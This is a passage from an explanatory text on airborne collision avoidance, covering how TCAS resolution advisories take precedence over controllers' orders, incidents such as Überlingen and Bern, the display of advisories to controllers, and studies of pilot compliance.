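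A crew must also comply promptly when the RA changes. The reversal logic in version 7.1 depends on crews being willing to follow one RA and then do the opposite a few seconds later. Without this duty, a crew could treat its first RA as final and keep climbing after the computers had reversed the plan. Its climb would then conflict with the other aircraft's new RA, while the crew believed it was obeying its own.

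The limit on deviation protects aircraft outside the encounter. Where controllers keep aircraft 1,000 ft apart vertically, a crew that climbs in the standard way for 36 seconds rises about 735 ft, to within about 265 ft of the next level. A crew that climbs harder than instructed, or keeps climbing after the computer's instruction to level off, could create a second conflict. Under the 1997 training objectives, if an RA only requires a crew to reduce its climb, and levelling off at the assigned height would satisfy it, the crew should level off there and so comply with both the computer and the controller.

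Telling the controller about an RA prevents further contrary orders. The Überlingen controller repeated his order partly because nobody had answered the first one. The 2003 text required crews to report every RA, including the direction of any deviation. The current text requires a report only when following the RA means departing from the controller's instruction or clearance, which spares a busy crew an unnecessary call. This duty still applies when the autopilot flies the manoeuvre.

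Finally, the crew must return promptly to its clearance and tell the controller that it is doing so. The controller plans the surrounding traffic assuming that each aircraft is following its clearance, so an aircraft that stays at its new height could be in space another is about to enter.

### Why the ban on opposite manoeuvres is separate

The ban on manoeuvring against an RA matters only when a crew does not follow the RA, which the rule sometimes allows. The crew must comply unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, but the ban has no exceptions. A crew with a good reason not to follow a climb RA therefore still may not descend.

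At Überlingen, the Tupolev lost all of the planned separation by descending, but would have lost only half by staying level. Under a rule that only required crews to comply with the advisory, both failures would count the same. The ban on flying opposite to the advisory limits the damage by preserving the separation that the other crew can still achieve alone.

In 2003, ICAO also gave a different reason for each duty. Pilots should follow the RA because the controller may not know about it. They should not manoeuvre against it because the other aircraft may have a complementary RA, and an opposite manoeuvre could take them into its path. The first reason would apply even if only one aircraft had ACAS, while the second concerns one crew's obligation to the other.

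Doing nothing does not always satisfy the ban. If an aircraft is already descending when it gets a climb RA, a crew that makes no change keeps descending, contrary to the RA. The 1997 objectives did not cover this case, because they only prohibited changing vertical speed in the wrong direction. The current ICAO text covers it in a note, with the warning that a "lack of manoeuvres" can also produce a vertical rate opposite to the RA and lead to a collision. The BFU proposed that the rule itself forbid pilots to maintain an opposite rate as well as to start one. That would have been clearer, since a crew may well remember the rule without its notes.

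A ban on manoeuvres contrary to an RA is not enough without an explicit ranking of the RA and the controller's instruction. The Tupolev's manual prohibited such manoeuvres, but it also described the controller's instructions as more important than TCAS. The crew had to break one instruction or the other, and the manual did not specify which. ICAO's rule removes the contradiction by requiring the crew to follow the RA when the two conflict.

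### Why the rule also binds controllers

Controllers had a duty during RAs before pilots did. In July 2002, PANS-ATM, the procedures for air traffic management, already prohibited controllers from trying to change an aircraft's flight path once its pilot had reported a manoeuvre due to an RA. The United States had a similar provision for controllers who knew about such a manoeuvre. ICAO thus used "shall" for controllers but only "should" for pilots, and the Überlingen collision showed the weakness of binding only one side.

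The controller's duty not to contradict an RA begins only when a crew reports one. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, but the controller did not hear the report. The Tupolev's crew never reported their RA. The prohibition therefore never took effect, and the controller broke no rule about RAs by repeating his order. Until the controller hears a report, which may never happen, the pilot's duty to disregard a contrary instruction is the only protection.

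The rule also tries to stop controllers who know about an RA from giving orders that pilots must not obey, because such orders can still have an effect. The Tupolev's pilot had just eased the descent when the second order came, and he then resumed it. If the rule bound only pilots, a controller who knew about the RA could still try to improve on it, and the crew would have to listen to, reject and perhaps answer repeated orders while flying an unfamiliar manoeuvre.

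Under SERA.11014, once a pilot reports an RA, the controller must not attempt to modify the flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller also stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from any other aircraft the manoeuvre directly affects, either when the aircraft leaves its clearance to comply with the RA or when the pilot reports the RA. Responsibility can therefore lapse before the controller knows. This is fair to the controller, who could not have provided the separation, but it does not stop the controller from giving an order in the meantime.

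The controller becomes responsible for separating the aircraft from other traffic again only after an acknowledged exchange with the crew. Either the crew reports that it has resumed its clearance and the controller acknowledges the report, or the controller issues a new clearance while the crew is still on its way back and the crew acknowledges it. Without such an exchange, the crew might assume that the controller had resumed separation while the controller was still waiting to hear from the crew.

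Controllers also may not be less careful with aircraft that carry collision-avoidance computers (ACAS). The PANS-ATM text that the BFU reprinted required them to give the same service to aircraft with and without ACAS, and to exclude ACAS from their decisions about separation. The computer's precedence in the last half-minute therefore does not extend to the controller's earlier work.

### The dispute over the pilot's judgement

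Pilots-in-command have final responsibility for their aircraft, and a fixed rule seems to take the decision away from them in the most dangerous half-minute of the flight. They may also have information the computer lacks, such as a clear view of the other aircraft. Yaizu gives this objection some support, because both crews finally avoided the collision by looking outside and flying against their RAs.

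Many pilots outside Russia shared the instinct to trust the controller. Learmount, reporting for Flight International soon after the Überlingen collision, heard from individual pilots at two British airlines, a Danish carrier, the Royal Air Force and two European pilots' unions. They thought they would probably have followed the controller's two urgent instructions too, although they knew their own procedures required the opposite. These were informal comments, not union policies. The chronology available at the time wrongly put the climb RA a second before the controller's first order, so the pilots were in effect admitting that they might have abandoned an RA they had already received.

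Russian pilots told Learmount that the controller took precedence, and Russian authorities confirmed it. European and American procedures gave the RA precedence, so crews from different countries could meet in the air while following opposite rules.

The BFU accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but argued that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The argument is persuasive for a night encounter at high speed, but less so in daylight when the crew can see the other aircraft well. Even then, the crew would have to be sure it was looking at the right aircraft and know what the other crew was about to do.

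That last condition is the most serious difficulty, and better judgement does not remove it. Suppose two crews receive complementary RAs, and each independently decides to fly the opposite way in 10% of such encounters. Both aircraft then move in the same direction whenever exactly one crew does so:

2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18% of encounters

In another 1%, both crews fly the opposite way, and the plan still works with the roles swapped. That is roughly what happened at Yaizu, though only at the last moment. A crew with an excellent reason to reverse its part of a sound plan can still fly into the other aircraft, because reversing works only if the other crew reverses too, and neither crew can find out in time what the other will do.

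The coordination argument applies fully only when both aircraft have RAs, which happens in a minority of encounters. But a crew cannot tell from its own RA whether the other aircraft has one or is about to get one. If a rule allowed discretion only when there was a single RA, pilots would therefore not know when they had that discretion.

ICAO nevertheless kept the discretion clause. The 2003 revision even extended it to cover the choice of the best course of action to "avert a potential collision" as well as to resolve a traffic conflict. The clause, now paragraph 3.1.3 of the chapter, applies to all the procedures that follow it, including the duty to follow an RA against a controller's instruction. Read literally, it would allow a pilot to set aside the whole rule. The BFU had objected to the older version because it gave pilots a freedom that was incompatible with the design of TCAS.

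A narrower reading is more plausible. The clause may protect a pilot who faces a danger that ICAO did not foresee, without allowing pilots to reconsider the RA whenever a controller disagrees. Otherwise the repeated "shall" in the list of duties would have little effect. ICAO could have made this explicit by limiting the clause to cases where following the RA would be dangerous. As the clause stands, a crew or airline that prefers the wider reading can still cite its wording in support.

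National texts differ on the discretion clause. SERA.11014 omits it, although a separate British rule preserves the pilot's responsibility to avert a collision. Malaysia's civil aviation authority, CAAM, includes the clause in its circular on conflicts between RAs and controllers' instructions. In the United States, the FAA's *AC 90 120*, which is not legally binding, advises that ACAS does not alter or diminish a crew's responsibility or authority to ensure a safe flight.

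The 1997 training objectives called for airlines to list in advance the cases in which a crew need not follow an RA, based on advice from the national authority. This is a better place for judgement because the people writing the list have time to compare cases and consider what the other aircraft will be doing. If airlines agree on the same list, two crews who have never spoken can act on the same decision.

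## Telling the overruled human what is happening

A precedence rule determines which instruction the pilot must follow, but it does not alert the controller that a resolution advisory (RA) has been issued. Until a crew reports the RA, the controller may keep giving contrary orders, as happened at Überlingen.

### What the crew says, and when

SKYbrary's *ACAS*, a guidance page for controllers in an online aviation safety reference, gives the standard phrases. A crew that starts to deviate from its clearance because of an RA says its call sign and "TCAS RA", and the controller answers "Roger". If the controller gives an order that contradicts the RA, the crew says "Unable, TCAS RA". Once the danger has passed, the crew says "Clear of conflict" and adds that it is returning to its clearance or has resumed it. The phrase "TCAS RA" does not include a direction, so the controller knows to stop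 giving orders but does not know which way the aircraft is going.

Crews often report RAs late or not at all. Doris Dehn, a EUROCONTROL psychologist writing in the safety magazine *HindSight* (2008), cited Swiss incident reports from 1999 to 2003 in which crews reported 28% of RAs correctly and in time and never reported another 28%. The other 44% were presumably reported late, incompletely or wrongly. SKYbrary's *RA Downlink* (2025) cites studies from 2009 in which pilots reported only 48% of climb and descend RAs, and in which half of all RAs were reported within 16 seconds. The second figure probably counts only reported RAs, since the two are otherwise hard to reconcile.

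Crews have good reasons for the delay. As Licu (2015) points out in *Why Display TCAS Resolution Advisories at Controller Working Positions*, pilots learn to fly the aircraft first, navigate second and communicate third. RAs are also rare, and some pilots have met one only in a simulator. When a real one comes, crews may use the wrong phrase or forget their call sign. More training would help, but crews are right to put the manoeuvre before the radio call.

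### How an RA can reach the ground without the pilot

An aircraft with an RA also transmits the details automatically. EUROCONTROL's technical study *FARADS* (2007) compares several ways a ground station can collect them.

A Mode S ground radar must request an RA report from the aircraft. The collision-avoidance computer stores the RA in the aircraft's transponder, which then adds a flag to its ordinary replies. When the rotating radar beam next passes over the aircraft, the radar receives a flagged reply, queries the transponder again and gets a report that identifies both aircraft. This exchange takes less than a tenth of a second, but it can't start until the beam reaches the aircraft. If the radar turns once every eight seconds, that wait averages four seconds and can be as long as eight.

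The aircraft also broadcasts the RA unprompted when it appears, whenever it changes and, in the version the study examined, about every eight seconds in between. The broadcast could be faster than waiting for the radar, but it needs a separate network of ground receivers, which did not exist. A receiver that missed the first message might also wait eight seconds for the next. The broadcast identifies its sender only by a radar code and does not identify the other aircraft. The study therefore preferred the radar report wherever Mode S radars were in place. Elsewhere it recommended a different broadcast, on the channel aircraft use to announce their positions. It rejected listening in on the messages between the two aircraft's computers, because these would reveal fewer than 70% of conflicts and ground stations would often miss them.

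EUROCONTROL wanted 95% of RAs to reach the control centre within 10 seconds. It would accept up to 5% missed RAs but no more than 1% false ones. A missed RA leaves the controller no worse off than without the system, whereas a false one could create doubt about who is keeping the aircraft apart.

EUROCONTROL's *FARADS (Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study) Close-out Report* (2007) uses a mathematical model to estimate how long a controller takes to learn of an RA, including technical delays and the time needed to notice and understand the message. A controller handling cruising traffic would learn of an RA from the pilot after 30 seconds on average, and from a Mode S radar within 9 seconds in 95% of cases. Later equipment is faster, and a ground system that combined several kinds of receiver delivered valid RAs within two seconds in a trial lasting more than three years, according to the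 SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs Europe's air traffic research programme.

Set against the 15 to 35 seconds between an RA and the closest approach, these delays leave the controller the following time.

| How the controller learns of the RA | Delay | Time left if the RA comes 15 seconds before | Time left if the RA comes 35 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's report, modelled average | 30 seconds | None | 5 seconds |
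| Mode S radar, 95% of cases | Up to 9 seconds | At least 6 seconds | At least 26 seconds |
| Combined receivers, delivery only | Up to 2 seconds | At least 13 seconds | At least 33 seconds |

The average spoken report thus comes too late to prevent most contrary orders. But even a fast display cannot prevent an order given before the RA, like the first one at Überlingen. The second order there came seven seconds after the RAs. If an RA report had arrived with each 12-second refresh of the controller's radar picture, it would have had at most a seven-in-twelve chance of preventing that order, even if he had read it instantly.

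It would almost certainly have arrived before his third message, which came 17 seconds after the RAs, provided the display worked in the radar's fallback mode. He would then have seen from the Boeing's descend RA that the height he was about to give for that aircraft was out of date.

### The recommendation and the trials

In its 2004 report on Überlingen, the BFU recommended that ICAO start developing a way to send RAs to controllers. *TCAS RA Display to Controllers* (2017), a study by Belgium's air navigation company, Belgocontrol, quotes the recommendation, which named Mode S radar and aircraft position broadcasts as possible channels. Danish investigators had already raised the idea in 2001 after an incident at Copenhagen, and ICAO had listed it for further study in April 2003. EUROCONTROL began its own feasibility study that year.

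EUROCONTROL's *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009) describes the first experiment, held in November 2003. Controllers watched replayed encounters with the RAs displayed. Most saw clear benefits and expected to give fewer contrary orders, but they could not intervene in the replays, so the experiment did not measure their performance.

A second experiment let controllers direct the traffic. According to EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2A Experimental Report* (2007), it involved 12 controllers from four European centres between October and December 2005. The experimenters varied whether the display showed RAs and whether pilots reported them promptly. In 48 runs, controllers gave only two contrary orders to aircraft with RAs, both when there was no display. This is weak evidence that the display helped, because if half the runs had no display, both orders would fall in that half about a quarter of the time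 by chance. The close-out report accordingly drew no statistical conclusion, although Dehn's article in *HindSight* later said the display had reduced the number of contrary orders.

These accounts also differ on whether the display narrowed controllers' attention. The close-out report says controllers understood the RA encounter better with the display but may have attended less to other aircraft. Dehn and SKYbrary say the simulations gave no evidence of such narrowing. With 12 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

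Simulators have trouble producing realistic resolution advisories (RAs) because controllers normally keep the aircraft apart. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* describes 2014 trials in Langen, Germany, which confirmed that the display was feasible. However, the trials could not reproduce authentic RAs, and they did not determine the best procedure or the safety gain. There is therefore much better evidence that controllers like the display than of how it affects what they do.

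### Where controllers see RAs

EUROCONTROL's 2025 guide says that some states display RAs to controllers but does not name those states. More is known about 2017, when Belgocontrol surveyed other countries.

| Country | Position in Belgocontrol's 2017 study |
|---|---|
| Czech Republic, Hungary | Among the first in Europe to display RAs |
| Luxembourg | Display introduced in 2009 |
| Belgium | Display in use; the study recommended keeping it |
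| Germany | Considering it |
| France, United States | Decided against it |
| United Kingdom | Regulator prohibited it |

By 2012, three of the seven states and service providers that had introduced the display had disabled it, at Tokyo, Belfast and Cardiff. One reason was that it added another alert to screens that already had many.

SESAR also lists Austria and Britain among the countries that use its system for receiving RAs. However, a centre can receive RAs and record them for later study without showing them to controllers. The European ATM Master Plan scheduled the display to be introduced between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023, but in 2025 ICAO still had no procedures for using it.

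Without common procedures, countries use the display differently. Czech controllers see a red symbol above the aircraft's call sign, with the direction of the RA, in less than two seconds. They remain responsible for separation until the pilot reports, but they are trained not to contradict the symbol. Hungarian rules require controllers to disregard the display when they issue a clearance. In practice, they usually wait for the pilot to confirm the RA, so the display influences them despite the rule. Some other systems show that an RA exists but not its direction.

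### The dispute over the display

IFATCA, the international federation of controllers, opposes sending resolution advisories (RAs) to controllers' screens. Auld (2015) explains this policy in *Why TCAS Downlinking Is a Bad Idea*. If authorities make the display compulsory, IFATCA will accept it only on conditions that include clear legal responsibilities, no delay, very few false alerts and compatibility with controllers' existing alarms.

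The pilots' federation, IFALPA, took the other side early on. Its *ACAS Improvements* (2003), a paper for an ICAO conference, asked for measures to let controllers recognise an aircraft's current RA status. Licu, who headed EUROCONTROL's safety unit, thought both federations were willing to accept the display if roles were clear. That seems to overstate IFATCA's willingness, since Auld wrote that IFATCA had to reject the idea until ICAO had standardised the procedures.

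Auld's most persuasive objection is that an automatic message confirms none of the things a crew's spoken report does, namely that there is an RA, that the crew is following it and that the aircraft is leaving its clearance. This is slightly overstated, because a valid message does show that the computer has issued an RA. But it doesn't show how the pilot is responding, and a controller who sees a climb RA on the display may wrongly assume that the aircraft will climb.

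False messages may be numerous, but filtering makes them a smaller problem. EUROCONTROL specialists told Belgocontrol that empty messages from faulty equipment could make up 95% of all messages, but that software could easily filter them out. Auld accepts that filtering has improved, but points out that a filter may still remove a real RA if it is too strict, or display one that no crew has received if it is too loose.

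A message can also be out of date. If the computers reverse an RA just after the radar beam has passed, the screen shows the old direction until the next sweep. Everything on a radar screen has this limitation, as SKYbrary notes, but a position that is a few seconds old is usually still roughly right, while an RA that old may point in exactly the wrong direction.

Better equipment cannot as easily settle the dispute over responsibility. The controller's responsibility ends when the pilot reports an RA or the aircraft departs from its clearance, not when a symbol appears on the screen. The symbol may also show an RA that requires no departure and that the pilot need not report. Britain's regulator feared that controllers who saw such RAs would stop giving instructions that the aircraft still needed. Dehn suggested displaying only the RAs that pilots have to report, which would remove much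 of this difficulty.

Lawyers at EUROCONTROL and DFS, Germany's air navigation company, suggested changing the rule so that the controller would give up responsibility, and stop trying to change the aircraft's path, once "informed of an RA" by any means. Belgocontrol's study objected that pilots do not know which centres have the display, so a crew could lose the controller's service without realising it. The objection is serious if the crew has a good reason not to follow the RA and is relying on the controller instead.

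It is not clear whether giving controllers the information or withholding it carries more legal risk. A court might blame a controller who had the information and misused it, or an organisation that withheld it. Licu thought the risk of being blamed for withholding it had perhaps persuaded many of the early adopters.

Auld also argued that the case for the display had weakened because pilots and controllers now followed the procedures better. Auld gave no figures and conceded that controllers still sometimes intervened after a report. Licu reports that controllers at the centres that use the display do not particularly feel they need it, but almost none would want to lose it.

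### What to show, and whether to block the order

A designer can show the overruled person the machine's advice, the crew's actual response, or both. At Yaizu, the trainee controller told the 747 to descend when he meant the DC-10. The RAs agreed with the order he thought he had given, so seeing only the advice might have reassured him. To discover the mistake, he needed to see that the 747 was descending.

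At Überlingen, by contrast, showing the controller only the RAs would have revealed the conflict, because he knew which aircraft he had told to descend. Showing only the aircraft's responses would have been less useful, since an aircraft takes several seconds to change course and the Tupolev appeared to be doing as he wished. A display that shows both would work in both cases, and it could mark an aircraft that is moving against its RA. The data for this are often available, because many modern aircraft can also send their rate of climb to a Mode S radar.

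The designer must also decide what the controller should do with this information. Licu describes a choice between treating the display as "for information only", giving it the same effect as a pilot's report, and not having it. The Czech arrangement suggests a better option, in which an RA on the screen can be enough reason to withhold a climb or descent order, but the controller remains responsible until the crew reports the RA or visibly leaves its clearance. That way, a crew that is not following its RA still has the controller's help.

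When aircraft are close and nobody has reported a resolution advisory (RA), EUROCONTROL advises controllers to order turns instead of climbs or descents. A turn may add separation without contradicting a vertical RA, although a crew busy with the RA may be unable to fly both. Controllers don't need a display of RAs to take this precaution, so it also protects aircraft whose RAs are never relayed to the ground.

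Software can discourage a contrary order more easily than it can block one. Controllers give urgent orders by voice, which software cannot readily stop in time. If an order is sent as text, software could hold it back or warn the controller before sending it. As long as false RAs are possible, a warning the controller can dismiss is safer than a block, because a block triggered by a false RA would stop the controller from helping a crew that has no advisory to follow.

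## Getting people to follow the rule

Since 2003, ICAO's procedures have required pilots to follow a resolution advisory (RA) even against a controller's order. Radar recordings from long after 2003 show many crews flying RAs too weakly, too forcefully or in the wrong direction. The recordings do not include what the controller was saying at the time, so they cannot show how often crews followed a controller's order instead of an RA.

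### How often crews respond correctly

The oldest figures come from Boston, where Lincoln Laboratory has used a radar since 1994 to record RAs within about 60 nautical miles. Zeitlin and colleagues reported that most pilots there did not respond promptly and correctly. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (Lee and Wolpert, 2011) quotes a study of the same area in which only 13% of responses were as prompt and as strong as the designers of TCAS II assumed. Another 64% were in the right direction but too slow or too gentle, and 23% were in the opposite direction. Some of the pilots who went the opposite way may have been flying under visual rules, which let them rely on what they can see outside.

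The 23% figure is more worrying than the 13% figure, which makes things look worse than they were because a crew that began a good climb a second or two late would have failed the test.

The newest figures are European. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used 12 months of radar data from the late 2010s, covering more than nine million flight hours over western and central Europe. They examined 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least eight seconds, since a shorter one may end before the crew can respond. They graded the responses in two ways, both described in IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), a guide for airlines. (IATA is the airlines' trade association.)

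Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the resolution advisory (RA) required, whatever the aircraft was doing before. Suppose an aircraft climbing at 2,000 ft/min gets a descend RA, and its crew reacts after five seconds with the standard 0.25 g. Eight seconds after the RA, the aircraft is still climbing at about 550 ft/min, so Method A counts this correct response as opposite. Method B allows for the reaction time and the acceleration, and counts the RA as followed. By 12 seconds the aircraft is descending at almost 1,400 ft/min, which is close enough to the required 1,500 for both methods to count the RA as followed.

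The choice of method makes a large difference. *TCAS Needs Your Help!* (2020), a joint statement by the pilots' and controllers' federations, IFALPA and IFATCA, took its figures from the study's first edition, which used only Method A. EUROCONTROL now quotes Method B.

| Data and test | Correct | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, response as TCAS II's designers assumed | 13% | 23% |
| Europe, Method A, first edition | 38% | 34% |
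| Europe, Method B, 8 seconds after the RA | 55% | – |
| Europe, Method B, 12 seconds after the RA | 54% | – |

The three European rows describe the same year of traffic, so the rise from 38% to 55% doesn't mean that flying improved. Later editions also removed some duplicate encounters and rounding errors, but these corrections were small. A regional ICAO safety advisory puts the share of wrongly flown RAs at 40 to 50%, but it cites EUROCONTROL, so it isn't independent confirmation.

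Method B is the fairer test, but its result is still poor. Allowing another four seconds made little difference, so slow reactions alone do not explain the failures. Radar is less accurate than the aircraft's own recorders would be, because the start of an RA can be off by four seconds and the tracking software smooths the aircraft's vertical speed. But errors of that size seem unlikely to account for failures in nearly half of all responses.

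None of this shows whether the 2003 rule changed behaviour. That would take the same measurement before and after, but the Boston and European studies covered different airspace and traffic and used different definitions. It is mildly encouraging that Michalski and Drozdowski found no significant difference between aircraft registered in countries under the European regulator and those registered elsewhere. In 2002, Russian and western European crews had learned opposite rules, and that kind of divide no longer shows up in the data, though some of the samples were small. Airline crews did better than cargo, business and military crews.

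The statistics exclude a few aircraft that could not have received an RA. About 0.6% of flights above 10,000 ft had TCAS set to give only traffic advisories, probably in most cases because the crew had selected the wrong mode. TCAS was out of service on another 1.4% of flights.

### A contrary order near Bern

On 10 June 2011, a Germanwings Airbus and a smaller Raytheon aircraft almost collided near Bern, in a conflict that closely resembled the one that led to the Überlingen collision. Hradecky's *Final report of near-miss (Bern) June 2011* (2013) summarises the Swiss investigation.

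A controller cleared the Airbus by radio to descend to 25,000 ft but entered 28,000 ft in the control system. None of the five controllers who handled the two aircraft noticed the difference. Other controllers, relying on the entry, cleared the Raytheon to climb to 27,000 ft. When one of them saw the Airbus below 28,000 ft, she told it to stay at 27,000 ft.

The Airbus crew had started to level off when they got an RA to keep descending. They followed the RA instead of the order they had just acknowledged. The Raytheon's crew got an RA to keep climbing, through the Airbus's altitude, and followed it for 14 seconds. Then their controller, who could not see the RAs, ordered them to descend immediately to 26,000 ft. They read the order back and descended, although the RA stayed in force for another 18 seconds.

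The controller then realised that both crews probably had RAs and told the Raytheon's crew to follow TCAS. They replied that they were doing so and had the traffic in sight. By then the aircraft were about 100 ft apart vertically. Both computers reversed their RAs, the Airbus crew climbed as instructed, and the vertical gap began to widen. The smallest separation on radar was 50 ft vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally, while the Airbus's TCAS recorded 130 ft vertically. The horizontal distance was far too large for the event to count as an NMAC, but the investigators judged the collision risk to be high.

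Both crews received an order that contradicted an RA, and only one obeyed the order. The investigators concluded that the Raytheon's crew was not familiar enough with TCAS. Both of its pilots were qualified as captains, had received TCAS training and knew about Überlingen, so ignorance of the rule does not explain the difference. The investigators also rejected surprise as an excuse, because the response to an RA is kept simple so that a surprised crew can carry it out.

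That conclusion is fair but comes close to restating what happened. The order to descend was probably harder to resist for two reasons. The crew had noticed an aircraft descending towards them before the first alert, and the RA told them to climb through its altitude, so descending would have looked like common sense. The order was also urgent and came from a person who appeared to know where both aircraft were.

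### Why crews depart from RAs

EUROCONTROL names three main reasons crews don't follow a resolution advisory (RA): they misread or mishear it, give priority to the controller, or make a manoeuvre of their own based on what they see or judge. Zeitlin and colleagues add high workload. Michalski and Drozdowski left the reasons to later research, and nobody has measured how often each one applies.

The cockpit traffic display can mislead a crew, as the view outside can. It shows the positions of other aircraft relative to the crew's own moving aircraft, usually without their tracks or identities, and it may leave some out. Controllers sometimes let two aircraft climb or descend through each other's altitude if the pilots keep each other in sight. A resolution advisory (RA) can still sound, and a crew that has just agreed to keep its own separation will be inclined to ignore it, though the rule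 does not allow this.

Nuisance alerts are correctly issued RAs that turn out to be unnecessary. They often arise when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards a level 1,000 ft above or below another aircraft, where its crew intends to level off. TCAS II has no information about that intention. Others occur on approaches to parallel runways. EUROCONTROL insists that pilots cannot tell at the time which RAs are unnecessary. That is surely right as a rule for the cockpit, but a pilot whose last RA was unnecessary has some reason to doubt the next one.

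Airlines can prevent many of these alerts. ICAO recommends a vertical speed of no more than 1,500 ft/min in the last 1,000 ft before the assigned level when there is traffic nearby. Airbus has a function that, after a traffic advisory, automatically slows the aircraft's climb or descent as it nears its assigned level. ACAS Xa should help more, since it issued about 60% fewer RAs than TCAS II in European simulations. But fewer RAs would give crews even less practice. Short-haul crews already get only about one RA every 3,000 flights, so a pilot who flies 500 a year can expect one roughly every six years.

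### "Adjust vertical speed"

The wording of one RA in TCAS II version 7.0, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", misled crews. It always meant that they should climb or descend more slowly, at 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 ft/min, but the announcement did not include that instruction, and crews had to read the new speed from an instrument. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a training presentation for pilots, reports numerous cases in which crews increased their vertical speed instead, and says that only chance prevented accidents.

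Even the correct response could cause trouble. A crew told to slow its climb to 500 ft/min might concentrate on holding that rate and climb through its assigned level, which could trigger an RA in the aircraft above.

Version 7.1 replaced the four possible speeds with one instruction, "Level off, level off". The crew reduces the aircraft's vertical speed to zero at once, without waiting for the next standard level. This is a bigger change than some encounters need, but crews are much less likely to respond in the wrong direction. European regulators required version 7.1 in new aircraft from March 2012 and in existing ones by December 2015.

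The change matters because "Level off" is now the most common first RA. But clearer wording can only solve part of the problem, because measured compliance was also low for climb and descend RAs, and few pilots can have misunderstood the word "climb". *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020), a EUROCONTROL presentation of early results from the radar study, reports that correct responses to these RAs never exceeded 30% and opposite responses reached 22%. Some of those crews may have been marked as noncompliant only because Method A is strict.

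### Modelling pilots who weigh the RA against other things

In place of the exact, obedient pilot that TCAS II's designers assumed, Lee and Wolpert modelled one who treats the RA as one piece of evidence among several. From interviews with pilots they identified three concerns, which are to avoid a collision, to stay on course and, other things being equal, to obey TCAS. Their simulated pilot prefers the vertical speed *a* that gives the highest value of:

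α₁ log(δ + d) − α₂ |v − a| − α₃ |T − a|

Here d is the smallest distance the aircraft will reach, v is the present vertical speed, T is the speed the RA requires, and δ is a small constant. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃, from largest to smallest, show how much the pilot cares about each concern. Because of the logarithm, increasing the distance from 100 to 200 ft counts about as much as increasing it from 1,000 to 2,000 ft.

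Suppose a pilot in level flight gets an RA to climb at 1,500 ft/min but is sure the other aircraft will pass well clear. The first term then hardly depends on what the pilot does. Climbing carries a penalty of 1,500 × α₂ for leaving the present course, and staying level carries a penalty of 1,500 × α₃ for disobeying. Since α₂ is larger, the pilot stays level. The same pilot would climb if the other aircraft seemed likely to pass very close. In this model, a pilot who is neither careless nor confused can still ignore an RA because they believe the alarm is false.

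The pilot must also guess what the other pilot will do. Lee and Wolpert model this with "level-K" reasoning, in which each player assumes the others reason one step less than they do. A level-0 pilot picks a vertical speed at random from a wide range around the RA. A level-1 pilot responds to a level-0 pilot, and a level-2 pilot responds to a level-1 pilot. The simulated pilots are level-2, and to reflect how little time a pilot has, they compare only a few randomly chosen vertical speeds.

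Under the model, training that stresses obedience could raise compliance by increasing α₃, and reducing false alarms could raise it by making pilots more likely to believe that an RA signals real danger. Non-compliance could also spread, since a pilot who expects the other crew to ignore its RA has less reason to rely on the joint plan.

Lee and Wolpert's model is more a way of thinking about the problem than a forecast. They set the weights by hand, let each pilot decide only once and discarded encounters in which the resolution advisory would have changed. Their formula also has no term for a controller's order. One could add the order as a fourth concern, but would then have to find out how much weight pilots give it. A designer of a precedence rule would most like to know that weight.

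### Training and checking

Simulator training is the usual remedy. IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend that instructors introduce RAs without warning where possible, so that crews practise while startled. The Bern pilots knew the rule and still did not apply it, which supports this approach. It would make sense to include a contrary order from a simulated controller, ideally several seconds after the crew has begun to follow the RA, since that is when the Raytheon's crew yielded to one.

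Training also has to teach crews not to overreact. At cruising speed, changing the aircraft's pitch by about two degrees is enough to reach the usual climb or descent rate of 1,500 ft/min. A much sharper maneuver may injure passengers or create a conflict with a third aircraft.

Airlines can check the results with flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of recordings from each flight. IATA and EUROCONTROL advise airlines to examine every RA, since there are so few. An analyst checks whether the crew responded in time and reached the right vertical speed. If the crew has filed a report, a safety manager can go through an animation of the flight with both pilots and arrange more training if they need it. If the crew hasn't filed one, typically only a designated "gatekeeper", who knows the pilots' identities and keeps them confidential, may contact the pilots. IATA and EUROCONTROL want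 crews to learn from these meetings. Punishing crews would give them a reason not to speak openly.

One debriefing helps only the pilots involved, and they may not see another RA for years. Looking for patterns across many RAs is more useful. An airline with 300,000 short-haul flights a year would have about 100 RAs to examine, enough to show whether its crews tend to react late or whether one approach route keeps producing nuisance alerts. How much either training or monitoring raises compliance is unknown, because neither the guide nor the radar study measures it.

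### Letting the autopilot fly the RA

A stronger remedy is to simplify the crew's task. Without flight director guidance, pilots disconnect the autopilot, find the green zone on the vertical speed scale and adjust the aircraft's pitch until the needle is inside it. A flight director shows on the main display how far to raise or lower the nose, so the pilot still flies the manoeuvre but no longer has to work it out from the speed scale.

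The Airbus system, AP/FD TCAS, offers this guidance and can also fly the RA through the autopilot. Airbus has fitted it to all A350s and A380s, to A330s built since April 2012 and to the A320 family since February 2017. When a traffic advisory sounds, the crew checks that automatic thrust is engaged and gets ready either to leave the autopilot on or to fly by hand. If an RA follows while the autopilot is on, the aircraft starts the manoeuvre without pilot action. It aims to climb or descend 200 ft/min faster than required, so that the crew can easily see on the vertical speed scale that it is complying.

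According to EUROCONTROL, the system is designed to perform at least as well as a pilot flying by hand. This is a specification, not a result from airline service. It allows a delay of up to three seconds with an acceleration of 0.15 g, four seconds with 0.20 g, or five seconds with 0.25 g. From level flight, each pair brings the aircraft to 1,500 ft/min in about eight seconds, as quickly as the standard pilot, and two of the pairs do so more gently.

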